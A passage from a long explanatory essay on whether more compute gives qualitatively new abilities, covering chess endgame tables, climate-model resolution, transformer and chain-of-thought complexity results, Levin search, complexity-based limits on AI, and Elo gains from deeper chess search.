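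Human analysts were sometimes right. In 1864 Alfred Crosskill claimed that a rook and bishop sometimes need more than fifty moves to beat a rook, and Ken Thompson's analysis confirmed it. Friedrich Amelung, a chess writer who died in 1909, thought two knights would lose to a rook and bishop. The world champion Max Euwe disagreed, but Stiller's later six-piece tables support Amelung's view.

The compute needed to add a piece is fairly predictable. *Op1*, from the free chess website Lichess, puts the number of legal positions at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ for seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ for eight, 90 times as many. At that rate, a thousand times the compute adds only one or two pieces. The choice of which positions to compute matters a good deal. Lichess now offers tables for most eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These tables contain only 1.3%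 of all eight-piece positions, but positions of this type make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

The contents of the next table are much harder to predict. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the longest forced wins as 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven, so some people expected more than 1,000 with eight. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky found a longest win of 584 moves. The comparison isn't exact, because his figure covers only endings without pawns and probably counts moves to the first capture rather than to checkmate. Still, knowing the whole procedure and roughly how much computation it needed did not let people predict the result.

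Whether the larger tables produce qualitatively new behaviour depends on which program is meant. For the program that builds the tables, a fifth piece is just a larger input, while for a program that consults them during a game, playing two bishops against a knight is the same task whichever tables it has. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a won eight-piece position in which an engine with smaller tables may shuffle its pieces for 100 moves without making progress. With the larger table, it could look up a winning move at every turn. The playing program can handle more positions because of compute used before the game, much as a language model gains from training.

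### Storms that need a finer grid

The trapezoid rule can also produce a sudden improvement. Adding a triangular spike 0.001 wide and 200 high to the curve y = x², centred on x = 0.355, raises the total area by 0.1 to about 0.4333. With 10 or 100 strips, every sampling point misses the spike, so the estimates are the same as before. With 1,000 strips, one point lands on the tip and the estimate jumps to 0.533. With 10,000 strips, the estimate is correct to eight decimal places. The error formula does not rule out this jump, because it assumes a limit on how sharply the curve bends.

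Storms cause a similar problem for climate models, which divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most global models have cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026, *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*). Thunderstorms are far smaller, so these models use a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of storms on a cell from its average conditions. With cells less than about 5 kilometres wide, a model directly calculates much of the rising air motion that drives a storm.

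Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, call this a "qualitative change". They simulated the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle with cells 1.25 kilometres wide. Running on 20,480 of the German supercomputer JUPITER's processors, the model simulated about 146 days per day of running time.

To compare the speeds of different models, Klocke and colleagues assume that the compute needed grows with the cube of the resolution. Halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells and requires a time step half as long, so the work grows eightfold. By this rule, a thousandfold increase in compute shrinks a model's cells from 40 kilometres to 4, which is small enough for storms to appear. The previous thousandfold increase, from 400 kilometres to 40, would not have produced them. Researchers could predict roughly what resolution storms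 would require because they already knew how large storms are.

*Resolving Tropical Cyclone Intensity in Models* (Davis, 2018) used records of Atlantic storms to estimate that models with cells a quarter of a degree wide, or about 28 kilometres, should generally produce too few of the strongest tropical cyclones. *On the Realism of Tropical Cyclone Intensification in Global Storm-Resolving Climate Models* (Baker, 2024) compared simulations with cells between 28 and 2.8 kilometres wide. Cyclones strengthened at close to the observed rate when the cells were 5 kilometres wide or less, and these models reproduced the rapid strengthening that is absent at typical climate-model resolutions.

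If the researchers had spent the extra compute simulating more years with 28-kilometre cells, they would have got many more cyclones with the same defect. Both approaches use the same equations for the motion of the air, but only the finer grid gives the model a new ability.

Modellers often switch off the formula for deep storms when they refine the grid, so more compute is not the whole explanation. In *Tropical cyclones in global storm-resolving models* (2021), Judt and colleagues compared nine models with fine grids and found that, broadly speaking, all of them produced realistic cyclones, but the details varied strongly with the model's design.

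A finer grid also leaves less compute for other things. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) points out that these models take too much compute for the large sets of runs that researchers need to measure uncertainty. By the cube rule, one run with 4-kilometre cells takes as much compute as a thousand with 40-kilometre cells. Saint-Martin and colleagues completed a 124-year simulation with 2.6-kilometre cells on about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service, but ran it only once. Its global pattern of rainfall changes broadly matched that of the coarser model that supplied its sea temperatures. The useful differences were local, particularly on small islands that the coarser model could not represent.

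### An automaton left running

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step by the same simple rule. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

One starting pattern, the R-pentomino, has five live cells. It grows into an irregular cluster, and at step 69 a small moving pattern called a glider breaks away. A run stopped after 50 steps would not show the glider. The activity continues until step 1,103, when only gliders and objects that stand still or blink remain. Running a thousand times as many steps would only move the gliders further away.

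Each step is a fixed-output procedure, and the five starting cells determine everything that follows, even though some automata offer no general shortcut to their later states. Nobody has given the automaton a task, so although the glider looks new, the automaton can do nothing at step 69 that it could not do at step 50. If someone added a test, such as one that reports any pattern that travels across the grid, a longer run would succeed where a shorter one failed. But the program would then be doing a simple form of search, because it would both generate patterns and test them.

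### What the extra compute may change

Whether a label such as "fixed-output" applies depends on both the algorithm and what the extra compute is allowed to change. For example, what a climate model gains from more compute depends on whether the compute is used to simulate more years or to make the grid cells smaller.

A climate model with a finer grid produces storms that the coarser model could not, although it neither chooses among candidates nor learns from data. A list that credits only search and learning with gains from more compute, as Sutton's essay comes close to doing, is therefore too short. Restricting the list to AI, as in the reply about calculators that Nielsen anticipated, avoids this objection, but the list then no longer covers computation in general. Endgame tables are less of a problem for the list, since building them involves comparing the moves in every position, which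 one could fairly call search.

The list is also too broad. A program that has examined every possible game of noughts and crosses has nothing left to search. A trained network's single pass cannot use more time, even though learning produced the network. Search can improve an answer only while there are candidates left to examine and a way to distinguish better ones from worse. Learning can help only while the data or experience still contain something useful that the network has not learned.

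## What is proved about extra steps

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs in general never stop benefiting from extra steps, though a particular program may have no use for them. In the last few years, researchers have proved related results about language models that write intermediate text before they answer.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns's result, now called the time hierarchy theorem, is about decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input ("Is this number prime?"). A program's budget is the number of steps it may take, which can grow with the length n of its input. The steps are those of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes single symbols on unlimited tapes. For any reasonable budget of at least n steps, some problems can be solved on a slightly faster-growing budget but not on the original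 one. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran point out in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) that without such a theorem, some fixed budget might be enough for every problem a computer can solve.

The proof constructs a problem that defeats every program on the smaller budget. Take budgets of n² and n³ steps, and consider this procedure:

1. Read the text of a program, n symbols long, which may end in meaningless comments.
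2. Run that program on its own text, stopping after n³ steps.
3. If the program has finished and answered yes, answer no. Otherwise answer yes.

This takes about n³ steps. If a program Q solved the same problem within a constant multiple of n² steps, we could add comments to Q until its text was long enough for n³ steps to be plenty to simulate it, then give Q this text as its input. The procedure would finish the simulation and return the opposite of Q's answer. Q would therefore get this input wrong, so no such Q can exist. The technique is called diagonalization because, in a table with programs down the side and their texts along the top, the new problem reverses every answer on the diagonal.

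The theorem compares rates of growth, so it does not cover multiplying a budget by a thousand: 1,000n² steps and n² steps count as the same budget. The theorem also compares the best possible programs for each budget, so it does not show whether a particular program, such as a calculator's, can use the extra steps.

The problem in that proof is artificial, and it is much harder to show that a useful problem needs many steps. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that deciding whether all the items in a list are different requires a circuit that grows slightly faster than the list. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to the input. The OpenAI proof's main result concerns multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes about n³ operations by the school method. The computer scientist Scott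 Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, explains that the lowest possible exponent for the number of operations is exactly 9/4, which settles a question open since the late 1960s.

### Why a single forward pass is shallow

Essentially all large language models are transformers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every position in the text, a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The network can process all positions at once, so a longer text requires more parallel work but no more sequential steps.

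*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits of logic gates. The most important class of circuits here is TC0. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (whether more than half of the inputs are 1) and can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the depth (the longest path from input to output) must stay constant.

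A forward pass fits into such a circuit. The most demanding part of each layer is the averaging, but circuits with MAJORITY gates can average n numbers in constant depth if each number has about log n bits. Every part of every layer can be replaced with a small circuit of this kind, and the number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has constant depth. With a fixed number of bits per number, the network can do even less. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places it in AC0, a class without MAJORITY gates, whose circuits provably cannot compute whether most of their inputs are 1.

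Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and you have a long list of instructions for rearranging them. You could find their final order by following the instructions one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 instructions. A large team could work faster by merging the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then merging the results in pairs. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds, or depth, still grows with the length of the list, but only logarithmically.

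Keeping the number of rounds constant seems to require far too many gates. To merge 1,000 instructions in three rounds, the team would have to merge ten at a time. Five cups have 120 possible rearrangements, so a table of results for every sequence of ten would need 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰. For a million instructions in three rounds, the table would need about 10²⁰⁸ entries. Most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit avoids this growth for five cups, although one does for four. If they are right, no transformer can solve the five-cup problem in a single forward pass for lists of every length.

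The limit is looser in practice than it sounds. If each round of merging took three layers, a 96-layer network could manage 32 rounds, enough for more than four billion instructions. A model of that size that fails on a list of fifty probably never learned to merge instructions in pairs, since fifty is far below the theorem's limit.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes a chain of thought can track the cups as a person would, by writing down the current order after each instruction and reading it back for the next one. Each forward pass is as shallow as before, but the number of passes that depend on one another grows with the length of the text.

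Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for different numbers of intermediate tokens. Their results, updated from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, are roughly as follows:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
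| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups; nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n. A few extra tokens add little, while a number proportional to the input's length removes the obstacle in the cup problem. The last row is less practical than it looks, because n³ is already a billion for an input of 1,000 tokens.

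Merrill and Sabharwal prove that chains of thought are this powerful by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all earlier moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there and reads off the symbol it wrote.

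The difficulty is that attention computes averages rather than sums, so position 6 on the tape appears as 6/10 at step ten and 6/20 at step twenty, and the two don't match. The network also has 1 divided by the step count, which gives the pairs (6/10, 1/10) and (6/20, 1/20). Both pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the transformer's normalisation rescales them to a standard length.

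Li and colleagues compare transformers with circuits instead. A transformer with T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, essentially by writing down the output of one gate at a time. They also trained small transformers on artificial data for four tasks. On three of them, composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, networks without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed. With a chain of thought, a few layers were enough. In the fourth task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and shallow circuits can solve it in parallel.

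### More tokens, more problems

Le and colleagues proved a hierarchy theorem for chains of thought in a November 2026 paper. If r(n) is a reasonable budget of at least n tokens, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve strictly more problems than transformers with r(n), for any ε above zero. For example, transformers can solve more problems with a budget that grows as n^1.01 than with one that grows as n. The theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that a single pass cannot solve the cup problem.

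Diagonalization doesn't work well here, because a transformer has no natural way to read a description of another transformer and simulate it. Le and colleagues instead use the theorem for Turing machines. A transformer that writes t tokens looks back at all earlier tokens each time, so a Turing machine needs roughly t² steps, and at most t³, to imitate it. Conversely, a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t tokens. Since Turing machines with t⁹ steps can solve more than those with t³, transformers with t⁹ tokens can solve more than those with t. This result is too coarse to show that transformers with n² tokens can solve more than those with n.

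They close the gap by padding the input. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that n tokens were as good as n², and take any problem that needs n³ tokens:

1. Lengthen each input with asterisks. An input of 100 tokens gets 1,000 of them, or n^1.5 in general.
2. Solving the original problem takes 100³, or a million tokens. This is about the square of the padded length, so the padded problem needs only a quadratic budget.
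3. By assumption, some other transformer solves the padded problem with a number of tokens proportional to the padded length, or a few thousand.
4. A transformer facing the original input can write the 1,000 asterisks itself, as part of its chain of thought, and then continue as that other transformer would. The total is still proportional to n^1.5, which is less than n².

So n² tokens would be as good as n³. Repeating the argument shows that they would also be as good as n⁵ and then n⁹, which contradicts the coarse result. The same argument works for smaller ε, with more repetitions.

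Because the transformer has to write the asterisks, the proof requires at least n tokens of reasoning. Le and colleagues leave shorter chains as an open question, though they expect the same answer. Shorter chains are common in practice. For example, the theorem does not cover a model that reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes 5,000 tokens about it. Like the original theorem, this theorem compares growth rates, so it cannot show that raising a model's limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens will let the model solve anything new.

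### One long chain or many short ones

With a thousand times more compute, a model can write one very long chain of thought or a thousand ordinary ones. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that for many important problems, running many ordinary chains is not enough. They compare a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles, in which many squares can be filled in independently, with one hard puzzle in which every square depends on the others. Both may take the same total work, but extra helpers speed up only the easy puzzles.

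They call a problem inherently serial if circuits of reasonable size cannot solve it in a depth that grows as some power of log n. By this definition the cup problem is not inherently serial, despite the title of Li and colleagues' paper, because merging in pairs takes only log n rounds. A better example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates given its diagram and inputs. Any problem in P can be quickly translated into this one, so a parallel shortcut for it would give a parallel shortcut for everything in P. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such shortcut exists. Some cellular automata are equally hard to predict, including Rule 110, which has only eight rules.

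Liu and colleagues extend the hypothesis to mathematical questions because a school word problem is also a chain of arithmetic operations in which later steps use earlier results. Their argument is less convincing for school problems, which usually take fewer than ten operations, well within the depth of one forward pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general while most real instances can be solved in parallel, and that a good approximation may be possible in parallel even if an exact answer is not.

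*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain of thought with a majority vote over many short ones. Given a network of points joined by lines, the model must find which of two destinations is connected to a starting point. If a widely believed conjecture holds, a single chain whose length is a fixed power of the number of points can always solve the task, but a majority vote over many chains of constant length barely beats chance. A TC0 circuit can compute each short chain, and another can compute the vote, so combining them still gives only a shallow circuit.

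Constant-length chains are an extreme case, so they also analysed a maze with d forks in a row. At each fork, one branch takes l steps to reach the next fork and the other takes 2l. A walker who guesses at every fork needs about 1.5 × l × d steps on average. With 400 forks, their formulas give a success rate of at least 99.9% for a budget of 2.4 × l × d steps. Half that budget is still longer than the shortest route, but its success rate is better than a coin toss by less than one part in 100,000. By my calculation from this bound, a majority vote would need more than a billion of the shorter attempts to be right two-thirds of the time. A user who could check a proposed route would need only one successful attempt, but the number of attempts needed to get one would still grow exponentially with the number of forks.

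The maze results make the simplifying assumption that the walker sees only the lines leading out of points already visited, whereas a transformer has the whole map in its input. Mirtaheri and colleagues give heuristic reasons for this assumption, and in their experiments with trained models, slightly shorter chains also sometimes needed far more attempts to compensate. Long chains have disadvantages too, because each new token has to attend to everything before it, and adding machines can't speed up a chain the way it can speed up separate attempts, which can run side by side.

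### Steps that add no depth

Running a network many times in sequence does not always help with serial problems. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, removing a little noise at each step. Liu and colleagues prove that if one run of the network can be computed in TC0, then the whole model can solve only problems in TC0, even with unlimited steps.

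The proof relies on each sampling step moving a diffusion model's output closer to a fixed target, the probability distribution over answers set by training. After T steps the remaining error is roughly d/T, plus an error from imperfect training, where d is the number of dimensions in which the answers can vary. If d stays the same for longer inputs, a fixed number of steps makes the right answer more likely than not. A fixed number of shallow runs is still shallow, and so is a majority vote over several samples, which removes the remaining mistakes. In the terms used earlier, a diffusion model is a refining procedure, and extra steps reduce its error much as extra strips do in the trapezoid rule.

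The theorem does not cover answers whose dimension grows with the input, so it may not apply to a diffusion model that writes out its working. It also does not cover a network trained for another purpose and then run in the same loop. Still, it fits what practitioners see. Liu and colleagues cite image generators that stop improving at about 300 steps and a language model that did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

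### Unlimited compute

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a short algorithm, now called Levin search, that can in principle keep finding new solutions as it is given more compute. It works on any problem whose solutions a program can check. It tries all possible programs and gives shorter ones more time. In round k, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ k bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, and it stops when a program's output passes the check.

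If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search succeeds after roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor, for every problem of this kind. In practice, this factor is prohibitively large. It is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit program, which is the length of a line or two of text. A thousand times more compute lets the search reach programs only ten bits longer, the same small gain as in the 2ⁿ row of Garey and Johnson's table.

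AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies a similar idea to an agent that acts in an unknown world. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. This weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever produce the next observation. A version that considers only programs of up to l bits, and runs each for t steps, takes about t × 2^l steps per decision. The weights depend on the programming language in which the programs are written, and a bad choice of language can make the agent behave badly.

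Such constructions can still help in thinking about which difficulties compute would remove. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) recommends imagining unlimited compute and data when working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because any difficulty that remains is a good candidate for a hard problem. A commenter, John_Maxwell, objected that some failures might appear only in the unlimited case. johnswentworth replied that a fault in one idealised algorithm proves little, since people with unlimited compute could use a different one.

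Levin search needs a way to check solutions, and AIXI needs a reward. Someone has to supply these, because no amount of compute can. We also can't infer from either construction how much a real system gains from a thousandfold increase in compute.

### From possible networks to trained ones

A theorem that transformers can solve a problem proves only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues' experiments show that training can find them for some small tasks, given plenty of examples. Liu and colleagues tried to prove something similar about serial compute in training, but report that they failed because theorems about learning are hard to prove.

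Their comparison of training with use shows why this matters. A 96-layer model can process a training text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential layer steps because it handles all the positions at once. Writing a text of the same length takes 96 × 32,768 steps, more than three million. A model may therefore have to use long chains of dependent steps after learning mostly from short ones. A later section describes experiments that test whether this works.

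The negative results have gaps too. Most of them assume that TC0 is smaller than P, which was still unproved when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026. They also concern a transformer that must be right on every input of every length. No theorem here rules out a model that is right on the inputs people actually give it, which may be just as useful.

### Does complexity theory limit AI?

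Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI can never become much more capable than people. Ramez Naam reasons that most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, so each gain in intelligence will take more compute than the last. Nathan Myhrvold adds that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so human mathematicians will still have work.

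In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen considers every step in the argument that complexity limits AI to be doubtful or false. The argument is that most tasks that matter belong to hard complexity classes, so agents can solve only small cases. The best agent would then solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, earn only slightly more from doing so, and have little effect in the long run.

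Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is hard in that sense, yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible. People can also often change the task, as when a warehouse owner whose robots see poorly paints lines on the floor.

Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two agents facing the same growth rate can differ enormously in speed. Even a better growth rate can make little practical difference, as a recent result on 3-SAT shows. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying many simple logical conditions at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, holds that the time needed for its hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Popular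 AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains that the refutation does not settle whether P equals NP. It has no practical use yet, because Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only with more than 10^10,000 variables, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026).

Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The long-run difference can be even larger when advantages compound, as they do for companies and investors.

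Myhrvold's version has held up worst. Chess and Go, which he gave as examples of what machines do well, are hard in the same sense that he thought would protect mathematics from machines. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a central algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. An AI system can evidently prove deep theorems about computational hardness without having a fast method for every hard problem.

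Branwen's objections seem to refute the general argument, though they do not show that any particular AI system will have large effects. Complexity still limits particular tasks. For example, nobody will find a well-chosen 128-bit encryption key by trying every possible key, but attackers rarely need to. Branwen points to the US National Security Agency, which got around strong encryption by stealing keys, tampering with hardware in the post and exploiting software faults.

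## Game-tree search

Levin search finds any solution that a program can check, but only after an impractical amount of work. Chess and Go programs also search, yet they play well after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, because they estimate who is winning without playing to the end. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how much stronger these programs become with more compute.

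### A tree with two moves

A game tree starts from the current position and branches at every legal move, then at every legal reply, and so on. Programmers call a single move by one player a ply. When a program stops looking ahead, it uses an evaluation function, which is a formula or neural network, to estimate how good the position is. Traditional chess formulas add up points for the pieces, with nine for a queen and one for a pawn, and adjust the total for features such as king safety.

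Suppose White can make a quiet move or capture a pawn, Black has two replies to each, and the evaluation function estimates White's chances as follows:

| Line of play | White's chances |
|---|---|
| Quiet move | 50% |
| Quiet move, Black trades knights | 50% |
| Quiet move, Black castles | 60% |
| Pawn capture | 70% |
| Pawn capture, Black castles | 90% |
| Pawn capture, Black traps White's queen | 20% |

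A program that looks one ply ahead captures the pawn. With two plies it can use **minimax**, which assumes that both sides choose what is best for them:

1. Evaluate the four positions after Black's replies.
2. Give each of White's moves the lower of its two values, because Black will choose that reply. The quiet move gets 50% and the capture 20%.
3. Play the move with the higher value, which is now the quiet one.

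In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) points out that minimax can guarantee a correct decision only by searching large parts of the tree to the end of the game, which is impossible in a large game. Programs therefore stop at some depth and treat their estimates as if they were correct.

**Alpha-beta pruning** gets the same result with less work. After valuing the quiet move at 50%, the program examines the capture and finds that Black can reply with the queen trap, which is worth 20%. The capture therefore can't be worth more than 20%, so the program skips Black's other reply, castling. If it had examined castling first, it would have had to examine both replies.

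Good move ordering greatly reduces the work of searching a large tree. With b moves in every position and an even depth d, minimax evaluates b^d final positions. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that alpha-beta with perfect ordering reduces this to 2b^(d/2) − 1. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so six plies take 85,749 evaluations instead of 1.8 billion. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35, which is called the effective branching factor.

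**Monte Carlo tree search**, the usual method in Go, grows the tree one position at a time and concentrates on the moves that look promising. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe its most popular version. Each round, or visit, goes like this:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest value of average result + c × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. On Black's turns, follow the move that is best for Black by the same rule.
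2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it and estimate its value with a formula, a neural network or random games played to the end.
3. Update the average of every position along the way.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best average. The term with the square root is a bonus for moves that have had few visits. With c = 0.5, the example develops as follows if the program happens to try castling first after the capture:

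| Visit | Position reached | Result | Average, quiet move | Average, pawn capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet move | 50% | 50% | none |
| 2 | Pawn capture | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | Capture, Black castles | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | Capture, queen trap | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | Quiet, knight trade | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 6 | Capture, queen trap | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | Quiet, Black castles | 60% | 53% | 50% |

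Before the fifth visit, the capture has the higher average, but its bonus is 0.34 after three visits, while the quiet move's is 0.59 after one. Average plus bonus is 0.94 for the capture and 1.09 for the quiet move, so the program visits the quiet move next. It captures the pawn if it stops after five visits, but not if it stops after seven. With more visits, Black's replies concentrate on the queen trap and the capture's average falls towards 20%. The method finds the best move given unlimited visits, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that the time this takes can, in the worst case, grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

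### Depth grows with the logarithm of compute

If each ply multiplies the work by an effective branching factor b, a search of d plies takes about C = b^d evaluations. Then d = log C / log b, so doubling the compute adds log 2 / log b plies, or 0.39 ply when b is 6. If a ply is worth 200 Elo, a doubling adds about 77 Elo. A thousandfold increase in compute adds 3.9 plies and, if the Elo gain per ply stays the same, about 770 Elo.

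Some programs have a much smaller branching factor. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth*, Ed Schröder estimates a factor of roughly 2 for ProDeo, so each doubling of compute adds about one ply. Programs reach such low factors partly by discarding moves that look bad without proving that they are. Each ply of such a search covers less of the tree, so Elo gains per ply are hard to compare between programs.

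### What an extra ply is worth

Ken Thompson ran the first experiments on search depth with his chess computer Belle, which he had play against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that an extra ply added an average of 246 Elo in Thompson's first experiment, which covered depths of three to eight plies. A second experiment, in which versions searching four to nine plies all played each other, gave 217 Elo per ply. Later researchers measured 195 to 232 Elo per ply with other programs. Two teams that varied time or speed instead of depth measured gains of 156 and 109 Elo per doubling.

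Heinz objects that these matches were too short. Most of the experiments, including Belle's, had about 20 games per match. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponds to a 191 Elo advantage, but by Heinz's formula for the margin of error, the true expected score could be anywhere between 56% and 94%, or about 40 to 480 Elo. Such matches show that deeper search helps, but they can't show whether the benefit shrinks as depth increases.

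Heinz ran the experiment again with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, and 1,050 to 3,000 games per match:

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy wins | Draws | Deeper copy loses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
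| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

In the version Heinz published in 2001, each match had 3,000 games, for a total of 24,000, and the gain again fell from 169 to 84 Elo. The decline is statistically solid. Haworth recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had first stated.

Much of the decline comes from increasingly frequent draws. Excluding draws, the deeper copy won 81% of games in the first match, 79% in the second-to-last and 75% in the last. Its advantage over the shallower copy therefore shrank much less than the Elo column suggests.

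Equal steps in depth are the right comparison for measuring the effect of compute, because each extra ply multiplies the compute by roughly the same factor. A chess programmer quoted in the wiki objects that fair matches would keep the ratio of depths constant, for example 6 against 5 and then 12 against 10. By that standard Fritz 6 shows no diminishing returns, since its last two steps add up to 185 Elo, more than the 159 for 6 against 5.

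Michael Hippke measured a much wider range in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He started with Stockfish 8, rated 3302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move, and repeatedly halved its thinking time to imitate slower computers. After each halving, the slower copy played against the faster one. Twelve halvings cut the compute by a factor of about 4,000 and lowered the rating to 1903. Counting up from the slowest version, the first six doublings of compute added 1,127 Elo and the last six only 272. The first doubling added 335 Elo and the last added 14.

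The individual figures are noisy, because many of the matches had only 100 games, which gives a standard error of up to 35 Elo. The overall pattern is clear despite the noise, and it also appears in a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3. There, the first doubling was worth 303 Elo and the last, to about four million positions per move, was worth 79. A rule such as "77 Elo per doubling" therefore holds for only part of the curve.

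In more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, Guid and Bratko (2007) found that the rate of diminishing returns also varied with the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function.

### Does self-play exaggerate the gains?

Chess programmers commonly think that self-play exaggerates the benefit of deeper search. Two copies of a program share the same evaluation function, so the copy that searches deeper finds nearly everything the other finds and also detects the other's mistakes. A different opponent makes different mistakes, which an extra ply may not reveal.

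In 2013 Diogo Ferreira calibrated search depths in the program Houdini against the ratings of human players and estimated a gain of about 66 Elo per ply, a third of Belle's figure. But Houdini discards far more moves than Belle did, so it needs less compute to search an extra ply. If each extra ply requires one doubling of compute, as it does for ProDeo, Houdini gains about 66 Elo per doubling, close to the 77 derived above. The calibration therefore doesn't isolate the effect of self-play.

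Neil Thompson and colleagues found that, across six decades of chess programs, each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 Elo, or about 73 Elo per doubling. Part of that gain came from better software, so faster hardware alone must have contributed less. Either self-play exaggerated Belle's gains or later programs had already reached the point where each doubling added less, and both are probably true.

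One can compare two programs without the rating scale by measuring how much compute makes them equally strong. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to match it. The gap between the programs must not be too wide, because a score of 100% does not correspond to any finite Elo difference. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against the much older Rebel 6.

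Exaggeration would change the size of the gains, and perhaps the shape of the curve, but the deeper copy still finds moves the shallower one misses.

### Smooth averages and sudden discoveries

The best chess program's rating rose steadily for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 larger than ten years of ordinary progress. However, progress on a single position can be abrupt.

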